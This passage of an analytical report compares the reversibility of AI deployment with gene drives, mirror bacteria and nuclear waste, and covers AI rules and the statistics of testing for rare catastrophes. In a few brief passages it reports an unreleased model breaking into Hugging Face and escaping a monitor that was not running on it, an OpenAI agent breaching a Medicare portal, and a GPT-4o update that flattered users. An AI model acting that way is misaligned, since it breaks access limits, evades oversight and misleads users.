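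This reasoning rests on what biologists know about ordinary immune systems, since nobody can test a mirror infection. Some biochemists have objected that the danger is remote and that restrictions could hold back useful work on mirror-image drugs, which the body breaks down slowly. The 2024 group opposed only work aimed at creating a living organism, so the two sides disagree less than it seems. Following the precautionary principle, the group put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build one. This is stricter than the advice on gene drives, which makes sense because a gene drive spreads only through animals that interbreed, and researchers can study it in cages. A mirror bacterium might infect many species, and the first living one would already be a hazard if it escaped.

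### Nuclear waste

Several countries plan to bury their most radioactive waste hundreds of metres underground, where it will stay hazardous for many thousands of years. Future generations might want it back because they discover a leak or find a use for it. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, worked with national waste organisations on a scale that describes how hard this would be at each stage:

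| Level | Where the waste is | What people must do to retrieve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In a store | Lift it out |
| 2 | In an open disposal cell underground | Reverse the steps that put it there |
| 3 | In a sealed cell | Remove the seal first |
| 4 | In a sealed section of the repository | Reopen the tunnels as well |
| 5 | In a closed repository | Dig new shafts and tunnels |
| 6 | In a closed repository, with decayed containers | Mine the waste itself |

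Retrieval takes more money, time and equipment at each successive level of the scale, with no point at which it suddenly becomes impossible. The scale is more useful than the labels "reversible" and "irreversible" because it lets a government decide how much difficulty to accept and when. French law, for example, requires the country's planned deep repository to remain reversible for at least a century.

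Germany had no such plan when it put about 126,000 containers of low- and medium-level radioactive waste in Asse, an old salt mine, between 1967 and 1978. It intended to leave them there. Groundwater later leaked in, and in 2013 parliament passed a law to speed up retrieval. More than ten years later, the operator was still preparing to retrieve the waste, at an expected cost of billions of euros.

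A closed repository is meant to stay safe even if nobody looks after it, so each step towards closure makes retrieval harder but also less likely to be needed.

### Four questions to ask about AI

Four questions recur in these assessments: whether the thing spreads or persists by itself, whether people can find it, whether a countermeasure exists before release, and whether it can be tested in stages. For AI, the answers differ greatly depending on how people use it.

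| | Spreads or persists by itself | People can find it | Countermeasure before release | Staged test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-propagating gene drive | Spreads | Yes, by testing trapped animals | Tried only in laboratories | Up to the first open release |
| Mirror bacterium | Would probably spread | Hard, since ordinary DNA tests would miss it | None adequate | Only on separate molecules |
| Buried nuclear waste | Persists | Yes, if records survive | Retrieval, at rising cost | Yes, at each level |
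| AI model hosted by its developer | No | Yes | An earlier version | Yes |
| AI model with published weights | Copies persist | Often not | A corrected version, which users can ignore | Only before publication |
| AI model built into essential services | Persists while people depend on it | Partly | Manual work, if anyone can still do it | Yes, but dependence grows afterwards |

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls, so the developer can withdraw it from everyone at once. In April 2025 OpenAI began removing an update to GPT-4o three days after releasing it, because the new version flattered users too much. Users didn't have to do anything to get the old version back.

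However, operators can't withdraw a faulty system until they detect the failure. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes a monitoring system that OpenAI introduced after an unreleased model broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. The system checks every token and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, which requires about 20% more computing. It hadn't been running on the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. A monitor for suspicious behaviour may also miss an ordinary mistake, such as a plausible but wrong dose.

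### Published weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had leaked them online, and Meta had no way to delete the copies. Like some other developers, Meta later published the weights of newer versions, and by March 2025 it had counted a billion downloads.

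A developer that finds a fault in a published model can release a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it and may not know who is using the old one. The same problem arose with Log4j, free software used in a vast number of products. Its maintainers released a fix for a serious security flaw in December 2021, within weeks of learning about it. Seven months later, a US government review board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for ten years or more, partly because many organisations didn't know that their products contained Log4j.

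Published weights should still be easier to recover from than a gene drive, because they don't copy themselves and each copy needs a computer and someone who wants to run it. If a model makes obvious mistakes, its users have a good reason to replace it. Being unable to recall the weights therefore probably matters more for deliberate misuse, where the user wants the old version, than for accidents. Among accidents, it matters most when the fault is hard to notice, or when the model is inside a product whose maker has gone out of business. Published weights can also help with recovery, because a hospital with its own copy can keep working when a distant provider fails.

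### Models that services can't do without

A developer might be able to switch off a model in seconds and yet be unable to do so safely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims a day and used to employ 500 people who processed 20 claims each. It introduces an AI system and keeps 100 of them. If it has to withdraw the system for 30 days, the remaining staff can process 2,000 claims a day, and 8,000 a day pile up:

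30 × 8,000 = 240,000 claims

Suppose that once the system returns, it and the staff can together process 12,000 claims a day. That is enough to handle new claims and 2,000 old ones each day, so clearing the backlog takes another 120 days. The one-month withdrawal has then caused five months of late payments. If the agency had withdrawn the system during a trial, while all 500 people still worked there, it would have had no backlog.

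The agency has moved down something like the waste scale. At first it can return to manual work overnight. Later it has to rehire, then retrain, and eventually it may have to write the procedures again because nobody remembers them. There is no single point at which withdrawal becomes impossible. Dismissing staff makes withdrawal harder mostly in return for lower costs, whereas sealing a waste repository makes retrieval harder in return for greater safety.

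A staged test can miss this. The system may pass a careful trial in which withdrawal is easy, and the agency may then lose its ability to withdraw it over the next five years, even if the software never changes. A fair test of reversibility would have to be repeated for as long as the system is in use.

### How AI rules define irreversible harm

Two sets of European rules, a California law and OpenAI's policy each set a threshold for serious AI harm, but they treat the permanence of that harm very differently.

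| Text | Threshold for serious harm | Role of permanence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, incident reporting | Includes a death or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure | Required for infrastructure disruption | Applies to the most capable general-purpose models; largely postponed for high-risk systems |
| EU code of practice | A significant effect on the EU market, linked to the most capable models | One factor among several | In use; companies choose whether to sign |
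| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Harm must be immediate or "irremediable" | In use, but OpenAI is rewriting it |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | None | In force since January 2026 |

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

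The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents. For most kinds of harm, including a death, serious damage to property and serious harm to the environment, the Act doesn't require the harm to be permanent. Disruption to critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply, has to be reported only if it is both serious and irreversible.

European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains what would count as irreversible:

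- People have to rebuild physical infrastructure or replace specialised equipment that isn't readily available.
- Water, soil or air is contaminated.
- Essential records, such as patient data or financial transactions, are lost or corrupted and nobody can reliably restore them.
- A critical point in a network, such as a power substation, is disabled and would take years to replace.
- A satellite is lost, and replacing it would take years.

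By this standard, the loss of a substation is irreversible even if engineers could replace it in three years. The Commission uses "irreversible" to mean roughly "very slow and expensive to repair", which is closer to the upper middle of the waste scale than to its end. That is sensible for a reporting rule, since proof of permanence would never arrive. Companies have two days to report a disruption of this kind, and they should send an initial report even if they don't yet know whether it is irreversible.

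The test still excludes a lot of serious disruption that can be reversed. If an AI system had caused the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, the disruption would have been serious but reversible, because operators restored almost all supply within a day. A two-week payments outage would also be reversible. A death during the blackout could make it reportable, though with a longer deadline of ten days.

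Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* points out another gap. In sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, including much critical infrastructure, the draft would limit AI Act reports to violations of fundamental rights, and operators would report other failures under their sector's rules. This avoids duplicate paperwork but could make it harder for AI regulators to notice that one model is failing in several sectors.

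The deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so they don't speed up detection. They could still shorten delays like the one in Australia, where OpenAI had documented its agent's breach of the Medicare portal at least 29 days before it told the agency. The EU's usual deadline is 15 days, although it isn't clear that the breach would have counted as a serious incident.

These rules only partly apply today. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or infrastructure, to December 2027 and August 2028. The reporting duty that the draft guidance explains covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before those dates. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents.

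Those developers can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025. It lists features that make a risk more likely to count as systemic, including speed, the potential to cascade, and being difficult or impossible to reverse. The last covers lasting changes that would take extraordinary effort to repair or could not be repaired at all. The code's definition is the best of the definitions for judging recovery because it treats reversal as a matter of degree and considers it alongside cascades.

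But these features matter only if a risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues criticise the AI Act for this restriction. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, which could miss a smaller system built deeply into critical infrastructure. They also argue that false statements produced on a large scale can destabilise institutions without meeting the Act's definition. Their criticism seems right for accidents, because the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to how many hospitals would stop working if it failed.

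### OpenAI's "irremediable" test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for the dangerous capabilities the company tracks most closely. The risk a capability creates must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last criterion means that people feel the harm immediately, or that it is inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy it.

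Because the criterion uses the word "or", a slow harm can qualify if nobody can repair it, and the criterion excludes only harms that are both slow and repairable. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It said it tracks self-improvement separately partly because the harm might be impossible to repair.

The same update stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that a company can reasonably leave out harms that people can deal with after they start, but objected that mass persuasion might be impossible to stop or undo. This is a general weakness of the criterion, because before a harm has ever happened, someone has to judge whether it is remediable, and an optimistic judgment removes it from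 the list.

For unreliable AI, the measurability criterion is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI requires tests of a model's capabilities that closely track the potential for harm. The danger in the benefits agency comes from how few staff remain, which no test of the model would reveal. A gradual loss of fallbacks could therefore be severe and irremediable and still fail to meet OpenAI's criteria.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023. It was still using the existing thresholds in September, when its *Path to Astra* classified a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time.

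### California's single-incident threshold

California's advanced AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk does not consider whether the harm can be undone. It covers only deaths, serious injuries and property damage from a single incident in which the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, evades human control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

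Ordinary mistakes mostly fall outside that list. Parametrix, which analyses technology outages for insurers, estimated that CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 cost the largest American companies about $5.4 billion. If an AI model had accidentally sent out an equally faulty update, the loss would have been well above $1 billion, but the model would not have done anything on the list. Much of the loss was also from lost business, which may not count as property damage. And $5.4 billion is far short of the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's framework.

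Counting one incident at a time also misses slow losses. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same AI system to decide which patients to see first, and its mistakes cause one extra death a year at each. That is 1,000 deaths a year, twenty times the threshold of 50, but each incident involves only one death. It is unclear whether a court would treat a shared fault as one incident.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to comply with both SB 53 and the EU code. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation is back on the list because European rules include it. OpenAI defines loss of control as being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. That definition could cover a country that can't shut down a model because its hospitals need it. But the company's risk tiers measure only what the model can do, such as work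 autonomously or evade monitoring, not how much people depend on it.

The accumulating damage that Kasirzadeh describes would be hard to report under any of these rules. A hospital that stops teaching pharmacists to dispense by hand has no incident to report, and no reporting deadline starts when its last pharmacist with that skill retires.

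## Why testing cannot measure the chance of a very rare catastrophe

A limit on catastrophic failures is useful only if someone can check that a system meets it. Testers can run the system many times and count the catastrophes, but if catastrophes are very rare, the count will almost certainly be zero, which doesn't prove that the system meets the limit.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that fits reasonably well with a clean record, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

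(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. If the true error rate were above 3/n, we would see n payments without an error less than 5% of the time, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. After 3,000 payments without an error, that limit is one in 1,000. But we can't tell from this record whether the agent fails once in 10,000 payments or once in 10 billion.

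Confirming that aircraft meet aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years of non-stop flying by 1,000 aircraft. A limit this strict is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would have about a 10% chance of such a failure within 30 years. Showing that AI causes a civilization-wide catastrophe less than once in 1,000 years would take 3,000 years without one, which is too long to wait.

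### The limits of software testing

In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a control system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Even if testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for one failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

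Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the falling failure rate does not avoid the need for long tests. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later one takes longer to find and fixing it achieves less. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which testing can rule out only with another long run without failures.

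Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But testers can't confirm that the failures are independent. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures happen once in 10 million hours, about a thousand times as often as independence would imply. A 100-year test would have a better than 90% chance of producing no joint failure. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

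Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean record should mean to someone who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate. After T hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is:

T / (T + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Much greater confidence requires other evidence, such as a simple design, a good record for the same methods, or a mathematical proof, but such evidence provides only limited assurance. By similar reasoning, a team whose last eight programs all met a strict standard has only a 90% chance of meeting it with the ninth. A proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

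Butler and Finelli's test times are longest for programs that respond many times a second. They calculated that if a system receives only one input a day, and testers can run ten inputs a second, the test would take 1.3 years. Companies can also speed up testing by running thousands of copies of an AI model at once, so they can measure fairly rare errors in single decisions. However, they have to know the right answer to every test. Such a test also leaves out much of what turns an error into a catastrophe, such as other systems that act on the error and the lack of staff who could take over.

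### What 270 million driverless miles show

Driverless cars are the best worked example because their use is easy to measure and human drivers' record provides a comparison. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. This figure follows from the rule of three, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles.

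Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below some limit. The random error in a count of N deaths is about √N, so an estimate within 20% of the truth, at 95% confidence, needs about 96 deaths. At the rate for human drivers, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. A fleet of 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would need only 14 years, as an engineer pointed out in December 2025 in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion. But those cars would have to be on public roads before anyone had shown that they were safe.

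Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026. Fortune reported that the company found 82% fewer injury crashes over that distance than comparable human drivers would have had. Injury crashes are common enough for this to be strong evidence. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 such crashes and Waymo had 180. Chance could easily shift the 180 by about 26 in either direction, which would put the reduction between 79% and 85%. The larger uncertainty is whether the comparison is fair, since Waymo did the analysis itself.

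The same mileage is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the human rate Kalra and Paddock used, we would expect about three deaths over that distance. Even no deaths would barely show that Waymo is no worse than that rate, and after a single death the 95% ceiling would be about 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that Waymo has also cut deaths by 82% would take about 1.5 billion miles without a death.

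Miles driven are the wrong unit for estimating the chance that the whole fleet fails, because the cars share software and a faulty update could affect all of them on the same day. Suppose Waymo has sent out 100 major updates and none has caused crashes across the fleet. The rule of three then shows only that fewer than about 3% of updates would cause such crashes, however many millions of miles the cars drove between updates.

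### Why a million runs may be worth a thousand

Frequent model changes limit how low a failure rate a company can claim. If a company runs a million tasks a month and replaces its model every three months, each version completes at most three million tasks. Even if the current version never failed, its record alone would not let the company claim a failure rate below one in a million. The company could add the records of older versions if it knew that the new one failed in the same ways, but Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

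Incident reports seldom include how much people used the system, so they usually can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Five hundred reported failures would be a rate of one in 10,000 if agents had done five million tasks, but one in 10 billion if they had done five trillion. Reports could rise because agents got worse, because people used them more, or because people became more willing to report failures.

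A test record also gives less information when the events in it are correlated. In the California data on self-driving test cars that Pan and colleagues analysed, Waymo's monthly counts of exits from autonomous mode varied about twice as much as they would if the exits were independent. Waymo's 224 exits therefore gave roughly as much information as 112 independent ones, too little to show a clear trend.

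Survey statisticians have a formula for this loss of information. If n runs come in groups of m, and r is the correlation between failures in the same group, the runs are worth about this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If r, the correlation between runs on the same day, is 0.1, a million runs in 100 daily groups of 10,000 are equivalent to about 1,000 independent runs. Seeing no failures then puts the failure rate below 3 in 1,000, instead of the 3 in a million that independent runs would give. If r is 1, all runs on the same day succeed or fail together, and the million runs are equivalent to only 100. Such shared failures matter most for a catastrophe, and the test includes only 100 trials of them.

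### Averages that miss the largest losses

Suppose a company does have a complete record of its losses. If they are heavy-tailed, the average can still mislead. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is:

P(loss > x) = (L / x)^a

L is the smallest possible loss, and a determines how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If a is above 1, the true average loss is a × L / (a − 1), and losses above x make up a fraction (L / x)^(a − 1) of that average. In the table, L is $1 million.

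| a | True average loss | Share of the average from the largest 1 in 1,000 losses | Share from the largest 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.5 million | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1.5 | $3 million | 10% | 1% |
| 1.1 | $11 million | 53% | 28% |

When a is 1.1, a company with 1,000 recorded losses has a 37% chance of having recorded none of the largest one-in-1,000 losses. If so, its recorded average would be around $5 million, less than half the true average. About nine in ten records of this length would give an average that is too low, and a few would give one that is far too high.

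If a is 1 or less, the true average is infinite, and the recorded average tends to keep rising as more losses are recorded. Real losses have a ceiling, so their average is finite, but it depends heavily on where that ceiling is, which can't be determined from a record without a worst case. Nobody can yet estimate a for AI accidents with any confidence, because the estimate would depend on the few largest losses in a very incomplete record.

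### Estimating rare outputs without waiting for them

Researchers have better ways to estimate a single model's chance of a rare failure than counting failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested two methods on small models. One searches for inputs that produce the rare output, and the other extrapolates from the model's internal scores. Both gave better estimates than random sampling, and the search method gave the better estimates of the two.

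Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from the most dangerous test questions. A model that refuses a harmful request nearly every time may still comply once in a million attempts, and that probability varies from one wording to the next. The researchers estimated it for each question, took the ten highest values, and projected how high the worst value would be among many more questions. They relied on a regularity from the statistics of extremes. If the worst probability is written as 10 to the power −k, then k tends to shrink by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in questions. Here is an invented example in which k shrinks by a third each time:

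| Number of questions | k | Chance that the worst question succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |

A developer who tested only 1,000 questions would probably see no failure, but the trend would give a warning. When the researchers used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. That is accurate enough to help decide whether to release a model. But they never forecast beyond a thousand times the number of questions tested, and they assumed that users would ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, while a catastrophe may well begin with a situation unlike anything in the test.

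*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling, which makes a rare event common and then corrects for the change. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collected its answers, and weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer half the time and the original gives it once in 10,000, each occurrence counts as 1/5,000. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

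The study also shows that such estimates can change greatly with the wording of a request. For one harmful request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion, but the highest chance among 25 ordinary rewordings was 1.5 in 1,000. A tiny probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave in general use.

Importance sampling can also fail without an obvious sign. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the unsafe version seldom produces some kinds of failure that the original does produce, the estimate can become very unstable or collapse. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, do not use the unsafe version. Their method pauses the original model partway through its answers, copies those that seem to be heading towards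 the rare event, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that the totals stay correct.

On a test where the true probability was about 1.2 in 100,000, the best versions of this method gave estimates that averaged within about 5% of the true value over 40 repetitions. Single repetitions varied by more than the probability itself, so one run would be a poor guide, and the gain over ordinary sampling was only about twofold. Liu and colleagues also widened the definition of harm after collecting the answers. At the widest definition, two earlier methods, including that of Angell and colleagues, underestimated the risk by about 60%, while most versions of the new method stayed within about 2%. This second result is more important because people often recognise a kind of harm only after it has happened, and the new method lets them reuse old samples when they do.

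All these methods need a definition of the failure and a reliable way to recognise it, usually another AI model. Most of the tests involved harmful requests or toxic text, though Angell and colleagues also measured made-up facts and flattery, which are closer to ordinary mistakes. They left agents and longer conversations to later work. The results are good evidence that developers can measure one model's rare outputs, but they don't give the probability that many systems will fail together and stay broken.

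### Scenario models and expert judgement

A scenario model, like the event trees used for reactors, divides a catastrophe into steps that people can measure separately. Suppose a catastrophe requires three failures: a bad update gets past testing, the automatic shutdown fails, and staff can't take over. If each has a 5% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 8,000. Confirming that limit directly would take about 24,000 trials without a catastrophe. Confirming each 5% limit takes 60 trials without that failure, or 180 altogether, although the chance that all three limits hold would then be about 86% instead of 95%.

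The best reason to build such models is that they greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. They work only if testers recreate the conditions that the earlier failures would leave, such as by running the staff drill with the shutdown already broken. Like event trees, they also leave out any scenario nobody thought of.

When researchers cannot measure a risk, they ask experts to estimate it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts estimated that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a greater than 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual.

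These figures are not estimates of permanent loss, because a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. They are also hard to combine. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The risks overlap heavily, so the implied chance is lower, but the survey doesn't estimate by how much. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as a summary of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. Nobody forecasting AI catastrophes has had the regular feedback that weather forecasters get every week. The survey is therefore better evidence about which risks worry experts most than about how likely any of them is.

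### When the estimate itself may be wrong

Any very small probability comes from an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as an example. If A means that the argument is sound, the chance of a catastrophe is:

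P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if A) × P(A) + P(catastrophe if not A) × P(not A)

A safety report usually gives only the first probability on the right. The true risk can't be lower than the last product, however small the reported number is.

Take the earlier example of ten safeguards, which all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but about 1% of the time if a tenth of those failures share a cause. If a developer reports the first figure, and there is a 1% chance that the second is the right one, the overall risk is at least:

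0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The real risk is then one in 10,000, a million times the reported figure, even though the developer is 99% sure that the safeguards fail independently. Adding an eleventh safeguard to the calculation would make the reported figure ten times smaller but leave the real risk almost unchanged.

The argument doesn't show that the risk is high. Even if the reasoning behind a low estimate is flawed, the chance of catastrophe may still be very small, just as a mistake in the proof that a bridge will stand doesn't make the bridge likely to fall. Estimates of high risk can be wrong too. But an estimate of one in ten billion can be too low by far more than it can be too high, so mistakes matter most in the lowest estimates.

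A second safety argument helps if it would still hold if the first were wrong. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong for unrelated reasons, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. Two analyses of the same test results aren't independent in this way, because a flaw in the tests would undermine both. A hospital would do better to combine the AI's test results with drills in which staff dispense medicines by hand, since a flaw in the tests wouldn't change what the staff can do.

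## Weighing an irreversible loss in the decision to deploy

Nobody can measure the chance of a very rare catastrophe, but companies and governments still have to decide whether to deploy systems that might cause one. They can deploy now, refuse altogether, or wait until they know more.

### What waiting is worth

Economists first worked out the value of waiting by studying decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop a wilderness that nobody could restore, given that people would later learn more about its value. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that a planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if the planner doesn't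 mind risk. A planner who keeps the forest can still build the road next year, but building it destroys the forest permanently.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system earns 10 in each of two periods and has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that causes a permanent loss of 150. Deploying it now is worth:

10 + 10 − 0.1 × 150 = 5

This is above zero, so a simple cost-benefit test would approve it. But suppose researchers will know by the start of the second period whether the flaw exists. A company that waits gives up the first 10, then deploys only if the system is safe:

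0.9 × 10 = 9

Waiting is worth 4 more than deploying now. With these earnings and this probability, waiting is better whenever the loss is above 110, but deployment passes the simple test for any loss below 200.

The result depends on the loss being permanent. Suppose instead that the flaw caused damage of 75 in each period, and the company could stop the damage by withdrawing the system after the first. Deploying now would be worth 10 − 0.1 × 75 = 2.5 in the first period and 9 in the second, for a total of 11.5, which is better than waiting.

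The OECD defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information that people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the example it is 9. A company that waited and learned nothing would expect to lose 5 by deploying in the second period (10 − 15), so it would never deploy, and its payoff would be 0. The information raises its expected payoff from 0 to 9. Financial economists, by contrast, usually use "option value" to mean the amount by which waiting beats acting now, which here is 4. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how the two ideas relate.

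Real tests also miss things. If a test catches a share s of flawed systems and never rejects a safe one, waiting for its result is worth:

9 − 14 × (1 − s)

The 14 is the 10% chance of a flaw times the net loss of 140 from deploying a flawed system in the second period. The value of a pause depends on what people learn during it. Waiting beats deploying now only if the test catches more than about 71% of flaws. If it catches half, waiting is worth only 2.

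The preference for waiting doesn't always hold. It is easiest to prove for all-or-nothing choices, but companies can usually choose how widely to deploy. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the preference holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to give up consumption in one period for more in another.

### When people learn only by deploying

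Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land, which Hanemann (1985) calls "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. AI developers often can't count on this. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot went wrong in long conversations, and Narayanan and Kapoor infer in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that its developers hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. If so, another year of the same tests might not have revealed the problem.

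If waiting teaches nothing, a small trial may be the best choice. Suppose the company in the example gives the system to a tenth of its customers in the first period. The trial earns 1 and risks a tenth of the loss, and it reveals whether the flaw exists:

1 − 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.5

This is almost as good as free information (9) and much better than deploying to everyone at once (5). But it works only if a small trial can do little damage. If the trial could cause the whole loss of 150, as the release of a gene drive or a mirror bacterium might, it would be worth 1 − 15 + 9 = −5, and the company would do better not to start.

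A trial can also be too small to reveal problems. Many of the failures described earlier happened only because a large number of systems shared a fault or because nobody could do the work by hand any more. If an AI pharmacist fails at ten hospitals, they can borrow staff from their neighbours, but that won't work if a thousand hospitals rely on the same system. The sensible response is to expand in steps large enough to expose new problems but small enough that a failure is survivable. This takes time, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-driving cars needed more than two decades because safety limited how much larger each round of testing could be than the last.

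Recent economic models of AI adoption disagree mainly about how people learn. Joshua Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), finds that faster adoption is generally better if regulators learn about harms from real-world use, especially if they can reverse adoption. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman are more cautious in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, society learns over time whether a disaster is coming, and industries that have adopted the new technology may be unable to go back to the old one, so it is best to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. If the damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, the model favours slower adoption of a faster-improving technology.

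These results don't really conflict, because Gans's argument is strongest for a chatbot that its developer can withdraw in an afternoon, while Acemoglu and Lensman's is strongest for a benefits agency that has dismissed most of its staff.

Even a model that leaves out learning can give very different answers depending on its assumptions. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones considered an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction. Under one standard assumption about how much people value extra income, society should run it for about 40 years and accept a total risk of roughly one in three. Under a somewhat more cautious assumption, the acceptable risk falls to a few per cent. None of these papers estimates how likely a disaster is, so they are more useful for identifying which facts matter than for deciding how fast to deploy.

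### Weitzman's dismal theorem

All of these calculations multiply a probability by a loss. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that the product can grow without limit, a result known as the dismal theorem.

It requires that each further cut in consumption hurt more than the last, so that losing half of a small income is worse than losing the same amount of money from a large one. It also requires a heavy tail of possible losses. In the table, welfare lost is 1/c − 1, where c is the share of consumption that people have left. Each row is a tenth as likely as the row above in the heavy-tailed case, while the probability falls much faster in the thin-tailed case.

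| Consumption left | Welfare lost | Heavy-tailed chance | Adds to expected loss | Thin-tailed chance | Adds to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
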